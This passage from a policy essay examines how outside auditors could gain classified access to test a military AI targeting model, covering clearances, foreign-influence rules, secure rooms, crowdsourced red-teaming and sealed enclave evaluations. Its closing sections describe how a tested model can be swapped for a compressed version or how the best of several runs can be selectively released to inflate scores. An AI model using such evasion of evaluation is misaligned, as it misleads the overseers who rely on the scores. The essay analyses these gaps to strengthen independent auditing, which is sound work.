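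Deeks's joint committee could also sponsor the auditors, and its permanent staff might understand AI better than most of GAO's auditors. But a new chair could cancel an audit that embarrassed the president's party. GAO is a safer choice for an audit that might last through an election.

### An FFRDC or a university consortium

An FFRDC would probably be the most capable tester. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counted 42 FFRDCs with 12 federal sponsors, so many agencies know how to set one up. A consortium could work like BRIDGES, with one cleared organisation supplying the rooms and paperwork and universities joining under its agreement.

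The Department of Energy would be a better sponsor than the Pentagon for either arrangement. It can clear its own contractors, and its laboratories have powerful classified computers. It may also be able to obtain the targeting model. In section 4(f) of NSPM-11, the White House told Energy, the Pentagon, the NSA and the intelligence director to start exchanging AI models and data across their classified networks by 3 October. If the targeting model were included, an Energy laboratory might be able to test a copy without an account on the command's system. The laboratory could measure how often the model misread a report, but it could not observe the command's operators.

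Critics can fairly say that an FFRDC exists to serve its sponsor, and that adding another customer to the agreement does not make it an auditor. Having more than one source of work helps, as it did for JASON when Energy kept it going. But Energy's laboratories also do a good deal of work for the Pentagon, so they too could lose money by upsetting it. An FFRDC also has no legal right to a reluctant agency's records.

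That last point is why GAO looks like the best sponsor for an audit the command doesn't want. GAO can hire the nonprofit's experts and perhaps rent an Energy laboratory's computers, but a contract could not give either of them GAO's rights. If the command wanted the test, an FFRDC would be quicker.

### The nonprofit's seven decisions with GAO as sponsor

Suppose GAO agrees to examine the targeting system and hires the nonprofit's twelve staff to run the test. The table covers the original seven decisions under current law.

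| Decision | Who can refuse without an independent sponsor | Who can refuse with GAO as sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sponsorship | The command, or a contractor that depends on it | GAO |
| 2. Facility clearance | DCSA | DCSA, unless GAO hires the testers as individuals |
| 3. Staff clearances | DCSA | The officials who vet GAO's staff and consultants |
| 4. Need-to-know | The command | The command, though GAO can demand most records and sue for some |
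| 5. Compartmented access | The command for its own programs; other agencies for theirs | The same |
| 6. A room and an account | The command | The command for the account; GAO can arrange a room |
| 7. Continued access | The command | GAO for the contract, the command for the account, and the executive branch for clearances |

The command would lose all power over sponsorship and could no longer end the nonprofit's contract. It would also have trouble hiding its past test results. But the gaps in GAO's legal rights would remain, so the command could hand over extensive documentation on the targeting system and still refuse to let anyone test it.

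Compartmented access may be harder to get than need-to-know because so many agencies are involved. If five agencies supply restricted reports to the system, and each independently has a 90% chance of admitting the testers, the chance that all five agree is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The 90% is invented, and agencies that talk to each other may not decide independently. Even if a sponsor persuaded the command, the testers could still lack access to some of the data.

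The executive branch can also still revoke a tester's clearance. GAO can keep paying that tester, but the tester can't go back into the room. If only two of the twelve understand how the model works internally, losing both could end the audit even though ten people still have access.

### What a statute would need

Congress could deal with most of the remaining refusals in a law of a few pages. Past disputes suggest that it should first address need-to-know. To prevent another argument like MIT's over whether the work is "essential", the law should name the audit, the system and the questions, and presume that GAO's testers need whatever information those questions require. For the targeting system, this would include the intelligence reports, the model's outputs, the strike records and the use of a working copy of the model. Naming the questions would also keep the command from agreeing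 only to a much easier test.

The presumption should have an exception that lets the command offer substitutes for its most sensitive reports, under a test like the one courts apply to classified evidence in criminal trials.

A deadline would prevent a repeat of MIT's 33-month wait. Thirty days would be demanding, but agencies already have only 20 days to answer a formal demand from GAO. If the command missed the deadline, the law could treat the testers' need-to-know as established. That rule would be too risky for the most tightly held compartments, where a source might be exposed because an official was on leave and didn't answer a letter. For those compartments, a missed deadline could instead send the decision automatically to a more senior official.

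Refusals should be in writing and name a senior official who takes responsibility, unlike the anonymous refusal that stopped the Justice Department's ethics office in 2006. The command should also have to disclose how many reports it withholds, even if it can't describe them, so that the auditors can work out how wrong their result might be. Suppose the command withholds 10% of the reports and the model misreads 4% of the rest, which is 3.6% of the total. The true error rate could be anywhere from 3.6%, if the model read every withheld report correctly, to 13.6%, if it misread them all, so a reader who saw only the 4% would be much too confident.

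Congress would need to hear about refusals promptly. The 30-day rule for the Pentagon's inspector general is a reasonable precedent, but the notice should include the reasons from the start. The notice should also have consequences for funding. Congress regularly uses defence laws to withhold part of an office's money until the Pentagon delivers a report, and it could similarly refuse to pay for more copies of the targeting system until GAO had tested it.

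The appeal should go to people outside the Pentagon. The interagency panel that already hears classification disputes could take it, with a technical adviser added and no vote for the department under audit. Its members know how to weigh secrecy and are used to overruling agencies, but they would have to learn what an AI test requires. A specialised court might be more independent, but it would probably take longer, and judges have been reluctant to decide these questions.

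Clearances should last for a fixed term that covers the audit and a repeat test, perhaps three years. DCSA could not then end the nonprofit's facility clearance for lack of other classified work. When Congress created the 9/11 Commission in 2002, it told agencies to clear the commission's staff quickly, "to the extent possible" under existing procedures. An AI audit law could use firmer wording and require vetting to start before the 30-day clock does. Otherwise the need-to-know decision would arrive long before anyone could act on it. With pre-cleared testers, from the reserve for example, a 30-day decision and a 30-day appeal would take about two months. New applicants wait about eight months for a Top Secret clearance, so the same process would take about ten months if each stage followed the last.

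A fixed term can't prevent every revocation, and it shouldn't, because investigators must be able to act the same day if they discover that a tester has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer. The law could require a reason specific to the tester for any revocation and preserve the existing right of appeal. It could also let GAO replace the tester within a few weeks and keep the test records in GAO's custody, so that the audit could continue. The unresolved appeals by Mark Zaid and the law firms will affect how much protection such a rule gives in practice. If the government wins broadly, a tester whose clearance was revoked as punishment might be unable to challenge the decision in court.

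These rules would have drawbacks even if they worked as Congress intended. Officials would spend time writing justifications, and some might withhold more than necessary out of caution. The panel would sometimes admit a tester who later leaked. Congress should probably begin with systems that already have thousands of users, where the added risk is small and many people depend on the results.

### Could the president refuse anyway?

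Government lawyers would probably argue that parts of this law are unconstitutional. They could quote the passage in *Egan* that bases the president's control of secrets on the role of commander in chief. They could also cite a 1996 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that Congress could not give officials a right to pass classified information to its members without a superior's permission. A law that forced the command to admit particular people looks rather similar to a law granting that right.

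Congress has a good argument that it can enact most of the statute. The Constitution lets it make rules for the armed forces and decide what to spend on them. Congress has regulated access to nuclear weapons data since 1946, and the criminal courts have applied its rules on classified evidence since 1980. In an influential 1952 opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when the president acts against the will of Congress. If Congress required the audit, a president who opposed it would have a weaker legal position than the Navy had in Egan's case, where the justices found that no statute provided for outside review.

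A president who acts against a statute can still win in court, though. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let the president disregard a law about passports because it held that only the president can recognize foreign governments. The Court has never decided whether the president also has exclusive control over access to secrets. It could have done so in 1989, after a district judge struck down a spending law that restricted the secrecy agreements officials had to sign. Instead, it vacated the ruling and warned the judge not to decide the constitutional question unless it was unavoidable.

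The statute should therefore give judges a way to avoid the question too. The easiest way is to let the president refuse, personally and in writing, and make everyone below the president obey the ordinary rules. The covert-action law, which Deeks uses as a model, does something like this. The president must approve an operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees, or in extraordinary cases only a few leaders of Congress. Presidents have generally worked within that system since 1991, while disputing some details. A similar rule for audits would leave the commander in chief in control and still prevent the officer who runs the targeting system from deciding whether anyone may test it.

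With that exception, the deadlines, written reasons and notices to Congress would probably survive a challenge. The presumption of need-to-know also has a good chance of surviving, since the president could always overcome it. Without the exception, the compulsory access rules might well fail. The spending limit is safer than a direct order, because the president cannot buy a targeting system without money from Congress. Government lawyers would still argue that Congress was using the budget to take away a power it could not remove directly.

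In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give the comptroller general, who heads GAO, power to execute a law, because Congress can remove that official from office. GAO could examine the targeting model and report that it was dangerous, but could not order the command to switch it off. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a congressional committee cannot overturn an executive decision by itself. The appeal panel therefore has to be in the executive branch or a court, and GAO and the committees can only argue before it or seek a change in the law.

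A determined president could still keep the auditors out under this statute, as President Bush kept out the ethics lawyers in 2006. But Bush was protecting one of the most secret programmes in the government, and he had only one inquiry to decide on. The Pentagon has many AI systems, and most of their commanders would find it hard to persuade a president to sign a letter to Congress explaining why auditors should not count the software's errors.

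## Can universities and nonprofits meet the conditions, and what do they give up?

After a sponsor makes its request, the nonprofit must still satisfy DCSA about its managers and foreign ties, and it needs a secure room and an approved computer. GAO could spare the nonprofit much of this by hiring the testers individually, because under the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies vet their own consultants. Either way, the testers would have to accept lasting limits on what they could say in public.

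### Who has to hold a clearance

The three officers every cleared organisation needs must hold clearances at the organisation's level and, barring exceptional circumstances, be US citizens. A nonprofit that wants to handle Top Secret reports therefore needs a director who can get a Top Secret clearance, even if the director never plans to read them. The director must also stay fully informed about the classified work and be accountable for it. If a non-American founder runs the nonprofit, giving a junior American the title of senior manager would not help, because the rule defines the senior manager as the person with ultimate authority over operations.

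According to DCSA's *Small Business FCL Briefing* (2024), a corporation's chair also needs a clearance, or a majority of the directors do if there is no chair. Other directors can go without one if the board formally excludes them from classified information and DCSA agrees. The board must also declare that an excluded person holds no position from which they could harm the classified work. This is harder to declare about a founder who raises most of the money than about one trustee among nine.

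At a university, the senior manager is the president. In *How to Become a Cleared Facility*, a briefing for university compliance staff, Millsaps, Fields and Allen (2022) warn that the president must know the classified programme in detail and report foreign travel and contacts. They advise universities to make sure their leaders understand this before looking for a sponsor.

A single manager who cannot get a clearance can delay an inquiry, as happened at MIT. Its vice president for research normally opens misconduct reviews. When Theodore Postol complained about the missile-defence review in 2001, the vice president was a Canadian citizen who could not get a clearance, so the provost had to oversee the inquiry. Canizares and colleagues describe the provost as "arguably one of the two busiest administrators at MIT" and say that this undoubtedly contributed to delays at every stage. A new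 vice president arrived that September but was not cleared until some time later. The committee advised MIT to keep at least one, and preferably two, senior officers below the provost cleared. MIT could pass the job to someone else, but the nonprofit may have only one or two managers.

### Foreign ties at an organisation without owners

The rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) apply to nonprofits as well as to companies with foreign shareholders. Under the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, an American organisation is under FOCI if a foreign interest could direct its decisions in a way that might expose secrets or harm its classified work. This power can come from a contract or from influence over who joins a board of trustees, and it counts even if nobody has used it. Anyone who is not a US citizen or national is a foreign interest, including a trustee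 who has held a green card for twenty years.

Applicants disclose their foreign ties by answering nine questions on the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). A nonprofit must say whether any foreigners sit on its board or manage it, and whether its managers also work for or advise foreign organisations. It must disclose grants, contracts and other agreements with foreign persons, which can include visa sponsorships. It must also break down its foreign members or participants by country. Universities must count the foreign graduate students and faculty in the school or programme that will do the work. GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026) lists a February 2026 revision of the form, so some of the wording may have changed.

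Two of the questions set thresholds for foreign income and gifts. An applicant must answer yes if a single foreign source supplied at least 5% of its income or gifts in the last fiscal year, or if all foreign sources together supplied at least 15%. Suppose the nonprofit raised $3 million, including $240,000 from a British foundation and $150,000 from other foreign donors. The British gift is 8% of its income, which is above the first threshold, but the foreign total of 13% is below the second. To get the British share under 5%, the nonprofit would have to replace just over $90,000 of the gift with American money.

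Answering yes doesn't disqualify a nonprofit. DCSA decides how much risk the foreign ties create, taking into account the sensitivity of the information, the foreign country's record of spying on the United States, and any security agreements between the two governments. A British donor would probably cause much less trouble than a Chinese one. But if DCSA finds that the nonprofit is under FOCI, it must treat the nonprofit as ineligible until they agree on measures to reduce the risk.

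Most of the well-known measures, such as handing a foreign owner's votes to American proxies, make no sense for an organisation without shares. The eCFR lists separate measures for foreign influence without ownership. The nonprofit could reduce its foreign income, change or end an agreement with a foreign partner, have independent board members oversee the classified work, or separate the team doing that work from everybody else. Its board and senior managers would then have to certify compliance every year.

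These measures are a reasonable way to protect secrets, but they could make an auditor less independent in other respects. A foreign foundation has no stake in whether the Pentagon's targeting software looks good. If the nonprofit replaced the foundation's money with fees from American agencies or technology companies, it would pass the FOCI test more easily but have more reason to worry about offending its funders.

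Some well-known AI evaluators would find these conditions harder to meet than others. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, is based in Berkeley, California, so it would have little trouble with the rule on location. Its eligibility would depend on details such as its managers' citizenship and the source of its donations. Apollo Research began in London. To hold a clearance, it would need an organisation that existed under American law and was located in the United States, and DCSA would ask whether people in Britain could direct that organisation. Even so, a lawyer at the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) said that even a company wholly owned from Britain or Canada would probably get approval with the right safeguards.

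### Staff who are not citizens

Clearing the organisation does not clear its foreign staff. Contractors must try to keep non-citizens out of work that may require classified access. In rare cases, DCSA can grant a non-citizen a limited access authorisation when a specific government contract urgently needs the person's unusual skills and no suitable American is readily available. A senior official of the contracting agency must also approve it.

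An outstanding specialist in language models might meet those conditions, but the authorisation would be nearly useless for evaluating the targeting system. It covers only Confidential and Secret information, and it excludes all intelligence information and anything that officials have not approved for release to the specialist's own country. The specialist therefore could not read the reports that the model was supposed to interpret. Non-citizens also cannot get the temporary clearances that some Americans receive while they wait for a decision.

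The nonprofit could still use foreign staff for much of the preparation, such as writing the testing software and trying it on public models with invented intelligence reports. Cleared colleagues could then take the software into the secure room, if the command's security staff approved it. If the test failed there, though, the people who wrote it could not look at the data to find out why.

### A secure room and a computer

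The nonprofit would probably prefer not to test the system on the command's own premises, where the command controls access. Building its own SCIF, the type of secure room required for compartmented intelligence, would be expensive. Public estimates come largely from firms that sell or rent secure space. Westway Workplace's *SCIF As A Service Throughout The United States* (2021), a press release, puts construction at $500 to $1,200 a square foot, or $500,000 to $1.2 million for a 1,000-square-foot room. Precision Federal's *Classified AI Above Secret* gives $250,000 to $750,000 for a modest SCIF with two or three workstations and a conference room, plus $50,000 to $150,000 a year to run it. On Precision Federal's figures, building a SCIF and running it for five years would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million, half of it up front.

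A few workstations may be enough for reading reports but not for running a large language model. The nonprofit would also need a trained, cleared employee to manage the security of any classified computers on its premises. In an organisation of twelve, this could take much of one person's time.

The wait may be a bigger problem than the cost. Early in 2025, Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* reported that accreditation typically took 12 to 18 months and could take twice as long under new requirements. Contractors' estimate in March 2026 was no higher, so the doubling may not have happened. Construction adds more time, and Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) says the whole process can take several years. For small companies, this creates the same circular problem that BRIDGES tried to solve for facility clearances.

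An alternative is to rent secure space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* proposed a five-year Pentagon pilot that would open privately run secure rooms and networks to small businesses, less traditional contractors and universities. It cited a survey of over 800 companies, 44% of which called access to classified environments the greatest barrier to working with the government. It proposed that the Pentagon pay nothing to set up the pilot, on the belief that a commercial market for such space already existed.

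Congress included a pilot of this kind in the fiscal 2025 defence act, according to NDIA, a defence industry association that had supported it. GovWin IQ's *Small Business Sections in the FY 2025 National Defense Authorization Act* lists it as section 874. The pilot appears to be the scheme, open to universities, that government and industry representatives discussed in March 2026. The space may be expensive, however. Holland & Knight (2025) told contractors to expect higher rents for newly accredited SCIFs because of the new construction standards.

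In September 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, announced a network of about 50 mobile SCIFs. One could in principle park near a university that would never build its own. Holland & Knight (2026) says it is unclear whether companies will have to pay to use them.

Shared rooms would solve a practical problem for the nonprofit but would not give it anything to test. The Federation's draft was meant for organisations that already had a facility clearance or a classified contract, so a tenant would still need a sponsor. The command would also have to agree to send its reports and a copy of the model to the rented room.

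### What the testers could no longer say

Each tester must sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government before seeing anything classified. The standard form, SF 312, binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing. People who receive compartmented intelligence also agree in writing to submit anything they write that draws on it, including fiction, for official review before showing it to anyone without the right access. Officials are supposed to answer within 30 working days. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over the earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information.

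The nonprofit would face an even broader restriction. Section 117.15 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a contractor to get approval before publishing even unclassified information about a classified contract. The contractor can usually disclose the contract's existence, general subject and total value without approval. The nonprofit could therefore announce that it was testing targeting software for $1 million, but it would need permission to say publicly that the command had supplied too few examples for a fair test.

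An independent sponsor would help here because the agency that awards the contract specifies where such requests must go. A command that had hired the nonprofit could therefore block the complaint. If GAO had hired the nonprofit, the request would go to an office that GAO named. The command would still decide which of its own information was classified, and the testers would have to mark their report accordingly.

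A university or nonprofit working as a contractor can challenge the agency in writing if it thinks information is wrongly classified. It can ask DCSA for help if it gets no answer within 60 days, and go to the interagency appeals panel after 120. The government may not punish a contractor for making a challenge. But four months may be too long to wait if the command is about to buy more copies of the system.

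The restrictions also cover leaked information, which stays classified even after it is published. If a newspaper printed the targeting model's error rate, any professor without a clearance could discuss it, but the nonprofit's testers would have to keep protecting the figure until the contracting agency told them otherwise. They could not correct the number even if the newspaper had got it wrong.

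Employment creates a more gradual pressure. A tester who spends three years on classified work may have few publications to show a university hiring committee, but will have a clearance that many defence contractors want. Losing the clearance would then mean losing most of the available jobs. That gives the tester a reason to avoid disputes over what to publish, even if no official threatens them. Tenured professors are better protected because they keep their salary if the government withdraws their access. A university may therefore be a better home for an auditor of classified AI than a small nonprofit, provided the university allows classified work.

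### Universities that keep secret research off campus

Many universities don't meet the conditions. According to Millsaps and colleagues, 45% of the universities in an association of export control officers did only fundamental research, which researchers can normally publish freely. They suggest that a university considering a clearance should ask whether its staff and students would support classified research, and whether the government's rules fit its own policies against discrimination. A department that admits students from any country would have to exclude most of its foreign students from a classified project.

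As of 2006, MIT's policies generally barred classified research from campus, with rare exceptions that needed the provost's approval, and all of its classified work took place at Lincoln Laboratory. Canizares and colleagues quote an earlier faculty committee, which concluded that public service was "the only rationale" for doing such research at MIT. An audit of military AI would fit that rationale rather well, but a doctoral student who worked on it might be unable to publish the thesis.

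Millsaps and colleagues list some less drastic options. A university with a facility clearance can do all the classified work at the sponsor's site. The sponsor can also give a professor a joint appointment and clear the professor as one of its own staff. Or the university can set up a company or nonprofit to hold the clearance, as long as the new organization is sufficiently independent, both legally and financially.

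The joint appointment seems best for a single audit because it doesn't affect the rest of the university. GAO, for instance, could hire two professors as consultants while their colleagues kept publishing as usual. A separate organisation makes more sense for auditors who expect years of work, but it has to pay for its own security staff, rooms and training. These can be a large investment, even though the government charges nothing to process a clearance. To cover those fixed costs, the organisation needs a steady supply of classified contracts, and most of them will come from agencies that own the systems it might want to criticise.

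### Theodore Postol's reasons for not looking

Some critics of military technology think they can do more good by refusing to see secrets. In June 2000, Postol was already arguing publicly that the planned missile defence could not tell warheads from decoys when three Pentagon security agents brought papers stamped "SECRET" to his office at MIT. He refused to look at the papers. Abel (2000), in *Critic Accuses Pentagon Of Trying To Silence Him*, reported that Postol saw the visit as "potential for entrapment and a means of intimidation".

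Postol, a former adviser to the head of the Navy, held Top Secret clearances from both the Pentagon and the Department of Energy. His criticism drew on documents from the lawsuit against TRW. He had set it out in a letter to the White House, which the Pentagon's missile-defence office classified after it had appeared on the internet. He said that if he read the agents' papers, he would have to stop discussing what they contained, even if it was identical to what he had published.

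The security service denied trying to silence him. Its spokeswoman said the agents had repeatedly tried to contact Postol first, and had come to deliver a letter explaining which parts of his own letter were classified. Jennifer Weeks, a former congressional military analyst, told Abel the visit could have been an attempt to silence him or a badly managed way of showing him classified information. Postol's reasoning holds up on either account, because after reading the service's letter he would no longer have been able to say he didn't know which parts of his own were classified.

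His public campaign also led to GAO's study of the missile test, MIT's inquiry and eventually the Pentagon's investigation, and 53 members of the House asked the FBI to look into his claims. An auditor who had signed a secrecy agreement covering the same facts might have written a better report but reached only a dozen officials.

But Postol could not check the system itself. According to Canizares and colleagues, the FBI attributed some of the discrepancies he had found to his use of a censored report that was "missing crucial scientific information". The censoring also led to his mistake about the warhead's signal. The MIT committee concluded that nobody could settle his accusations without classified documents, and pointed out that people cannot use classified information to answer charges in public. The two Lincoln Laboratory scientists, whom newspapers had named, waited years for a decision.

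How much a critic loses by staying outside the clearance system depends on the question. Anyone can argue in public about whether a few balloons could fool an infrared sensor, since that is partly a matter of physics. But judging whether TRW's software had picked out the mock warhead from a particular set of readings required those readings. The nonprofit wants to know how often one model misreads one command's reports, and judging that likewise requires access to the particular model and reports.

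The nonprofit could try to do both by dividing its staff. Five of the twelve might get clearances and test the system, while the other seven wrote about military AI from public sources and never discussed the classified work with them. The seven would avoid lifelong secrecy agreements, but the contract's limits on publicity would still apply to the whole organisation. The arrangement would also require unusual restraint in a small office, since the five would sometimes be forbidden to correct a mistake that a colleague was publishing.

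## How much could outsiders test without a clearance?

Besides reading public documents, the seven uncleared staff in that divided office could test the commercial model behind the targeting system, try models on invented military tasks, or write a test for cleared people to run inside the system. They wouldn't need a sponsor, but the command would still have to agree to any test on its own network.

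### Testing the commercial model

In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks, according to Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026). Anyone can buy access to the commercial versions of many such models. If the nonprofit found out which model the command used, it could invent a thousand intelligence reports and count how many the commercial version misread. That would be an audit of the commercial version only, at level 1, the lowest assurance level.

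The command may be using a different version from the commercial one. Developers often fine-tune a model for a customer, which means training it further on chosen examples. Anthropic says its Claude Gov models for national security customers refuse less often when they handle classified material, so a refusal rate measured on the commercial version would be wrong for them. The company also says they went through the same safety testing as its other models. In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to let companies train copies of their models on classified data, after trials with unclassified data, The Decoder reported. Training on such data would be new, according to OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*.

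Real intelligence reports also differ from invented ones. They probably contain code names and half-finished sentences, and an enemy may have planted some of the reports to mislead. Operators read the model's answers under time pressure, which affects how many mistakes they catch.

Connected software can raise or lower the error rate. Suppose the commercial model misreads 4% of reports (another invented figure). If the targeting system has a check that catches half of the misreadings, the operator sees misreadings of only 2% of reports. If the system instead has the model read three reports and combines the answers, the chance of at least one misreading is 1 − 0.96³, or about 12%. The nonprofit could not tell from outside which figure was closer to the truth.

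Bad results on the commercial model are therefore stronger evidence about the targeting system than good ones. If the commercial model often reads "no longer at the depot" as "at the depot", a version fine-tuned from it may well have the same fault, and the nonprofit can publicly ask whether the command has checked. A good result is weak evidence about the targeting system, and if the fault is rare, it may be weak evidence about the commercial model too. A model that makes a dangerous mistake 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 200 independent tests without one (0.985²⁰⁰).

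Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends that agencies set their expectations in advance, begin with low-stakes tasks and unclassified information, and then repeat the tests in increasingly realistic conditions. Outsiders could do some of the early work but not the later tests. They also could not confirm from a model's answers alone that it was the expected version or that its developer had fine-tuned it as agreed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that red-team tests in general have this limit.

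### The Pentagon's crowdsourced pilot

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office sponsored a pilot in which Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, organised red-teaming of AI for military medicine. More than 200 people compared three popular language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

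Most of the testers were insiders, although the organiser was an outsider. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* describes them as agency clinicians and healthcare analysts. They came from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. This was sensible, since a military doctor is more likely than a member of the public to notice a dangerous omission in a patient's notes. But the Pentagon commissioned the exercise and supplied the experts, so it is not an example of an audit that an agency didn't want. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* notes that an earlier exercise, in spring 2024, had offered a financial bounty.

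The 800 findings work out at about four per participant, but to estimate an error rate, the organisers would need to know how many attempts the testers made and how closely these resembled ordinary use. People trying to break a chatbot will find more faults than a nurse asking it about a dosage. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that independent evaluators' distinctive job is to judge whether a test's design supports the claim somebody wants to make from it. The pilot's design supports the claim that these models had many possible faults worth fixing. The Pentagon also expected the pilot to produce test datasets for judging future vendors and tools, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025).

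The nonprofit could do something similar by hiring retired intelligence analysts to write reports about an invented war. It could then publish how several commercial models handled the reports, without asking the Pentagon. Nobody outside could say how closely the invented reports resembled real ones. The command could settle that by running both sets through its own system and releasing only the two error rates.

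### Sealed tests

In a sealed test, the outsider writes the questions, cleared staff run them inside the secure system, and only agreed scores come out. Engineers have developed most of the tools for this kind of test on commercial models, where the tester wants to hide the questions and the company wants to hide the model.

These tools rely on secure enclaves, which are processors that encrypt the data they are working on so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave also produces a signed record of the software it is running. The record contains a hash, which is a short string calculated from the software. If anyone alters the software, the hash changes. Before sending anything secret, each side can check that the hash matches the software it agreed to.

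OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for this purpose, tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the real secrets. The parties agreed on the test and ran it during a 28-minute call, of which the computation took just over one minute.

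In 2026 the partners ran tests with real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing nonprofit run by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from a safety test, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes the procedure. One party starts the enclave, and both check its signed record. Each then uploads its encrypted material and reviews the other's code. A party may hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts call only approved functions. The enclave runs the test only after both parties approve it, then sends the results to the recipients they agreed on.

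The pilot fell short of this design in some respects. Google could not rewrite all of its code in a form that AVERI could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's record, so AVERI had to trust Google more than intended. The public also did not learn how safe the model was. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI graded the answers and reported to Google in confidence, and nobody published a score.

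Google still sees a use for the method in government. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) mentions government bodies and cybersecurity tests as cases where it will matter more. In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined to research methods for testing AI when the data, models or questions must stay confidential. National security is one possible reason for that confidentiality, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The agreement does not give OpenMined the right to test a military system.

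NIST also runs a simpler scheme, which relies on a trusted host instead of special hardware. In its AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST (2026) launched in July, outsiders supply a task and data that nobody else has seen. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them and publishes the scores by name with a measure of uncertainty. The nonprofit could offer its invented intelligence reports, although NIST will choose early datasets partly for how easily it can add them. The command could not send its real reports, because NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that isn't secret. The programme started with only three tests and results from one model. NIST also warns against assuming that a model will do as well on new data.

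### A sealed test of the targeting system

The test range that NSPM-11 calls for might eventually host such tests. On the command's own network, one could work as follows.

1. The nonprofit writes invented reports, scoring rules and a procedure for drawing a random sample of real reports. Cleared analysts from outside the command write the correct answers for the real ones.
2. The nonprofit and the command register the plan with another body, such as GAO. They also agree which scores the command will release.
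3. The command calculates a hash of the model, its standing instructions and its connected software, and adds this to the register.
4. Cleared staff load the model and the test into an enclave on the secure network and check both against the register.
5. The enclave runs the test and signs a record that ties the score to those exact versions.
6. A security officer checks that the output contains only the agreed scores, then releases it with the signed record.

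This would answer the command's best argument against the nonprofit, because no uncleared person would see a classified report. But a security officer may reasonably refuse to load software onto a secret network without reading it, and if the command's staff read the questions first, they could practise on them. As a compromise, GAO's cleared staff could inspect the test and keep it from the command until the run. The command might also classify the error rate as information about a weakness, so the parties need to agree on the scores in advance.

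#### Was it the right model?

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that ties a score to hashes of the model, the test code and the data, and puts the signed record in a public log. When someone later uses the model in an enclave, the enclave checks the model's hash against the log and stops if they don't match.

Their results show why the exact version of a model matters. Memory limits forced them to use a compressed copy of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, which answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on a general knowledge test. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a standard graphics processor, partly because it could handle longer inputs. If a command tested the full model but gave operators a compressed one, it could release a genuine score that overstated how well the operators' model performed. The prototype also cost about 22 times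 as much to run as the standard setup, though the later Gemini pilot used a faster kind of enclave.

For the targeting system, a signed record from the test would not be enough. The operators' system would also have to produce a matching record on an ordinary working day, ideally a day that someone outside the command chose. Even then, the hash would not cover a database that changes every hour. The nonprofit would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the guarantee fails if the manufacturer helps the computer's owner cheat or if the chip's secret keys leak.

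### Five versions and one score

A signed record can prove that a score is genuine without proving that it is the only one. Suppose the command has five versions of its model, and each really misreads 10% of reports. It tests each one on a fresh random sample of 400 reports and releases only the best score.

Chance typically moves each score about 1.5 percentage points from the true rate (the standard error, √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400)). The lowest of five such scores is on average about 1.16 standard errors below the true rate, so the released score will average about 8.3%, although no version has a true rate below 10%. If all five versions were tested on the same 400 reports, their random errors would partly overlap, and the bias would be smaller.

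A pass mark makes this worse. Suppose Congress will pay for more copies of the system only if the score is 8% or lower. One version has about a 10% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, even if nobody falsifies a result.

Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before one release. To see how much luck could contribute, they entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, but the identical copies are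 a fair demonstration of the effect of luck.

Registering the test in advance helps because the register lists the versions, the number of runs, the sample size and the scores due for release. If it lists five runs and the nonprofit receives one score, the nonprofit knows that four are missing. The command can still try five versions and pick the best, but it should then test that version on 400 new reports. In the example, the second score would average 10%. Or the parties could set a harder pass mark, one that each version had only a 2% chance of reaching by luck, so that the chance of at least one of the five passing by luck stayed at about 10%.

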